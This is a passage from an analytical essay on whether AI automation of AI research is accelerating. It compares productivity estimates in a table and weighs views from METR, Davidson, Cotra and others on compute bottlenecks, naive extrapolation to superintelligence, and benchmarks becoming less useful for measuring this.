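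AI progress also sped up in 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models, but then held steady at the new rate. The present speed-up could level off in the same way. It may not have done so yet, since dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times. The measurements are too noisy to confirm this.

The next table repeats the 9 per cent calculation with the newer figures to see whether each point of capability now adds more to research than it used to. We use Anthropic's index for the later periods and assume growth of about 29 points a year since April.

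| Period | Researchers' productivity, compared with no AI | Points gained | Increase per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 | 1 to 4 times | 16 | 9% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, by staff reports | 2 to 4 times | About 8 | 9% |
| April to October 2026, by staff reports | 4 to 12 times | About 14 | 8% |
| April to October 2026, by Greenblatt's and Cotra's estimates | 1.6 to 10 times | About 14 | 14% |

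Staff reports don't show a rising return. The outside estimates come close to the 15 per cent threshold, but they depend on Cotra's assumption that AI caused the doubling. All four rows also measure people's productivity, so total research effort rose by less. Anthropic's index may use a different scale from Epoch AI's, in which case 15 per cent is the wrong threshold for the last three rows.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of the loop, reaches a similar judgement by different reasoning in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. More capable models evidently add much more research labour than he had thought, but it is less clear how much that labour can achieve without more experiments.

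Davidson argues that a doubling driven by labour rules out the strongest claims about a compute shortage, though a shortage could still appear later. The doubling rules out less if Tadepalli is right that R&D compute also grew. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect the speed-up to compound, and calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes each gain in capability will keep adding enough research effort to outweigh diminishing returns, and the available figures can't establish this.

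Another approach is to look for acceleration in AI's discoveries instead of its benchmark scores. In an August note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. The largest wave of AI results in mathematics came after the note, so an update would probably look quite different. Of the three fields, only algorithms feed directly into the loop.

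Benchmarks are becoming less useful for this purpose. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve.
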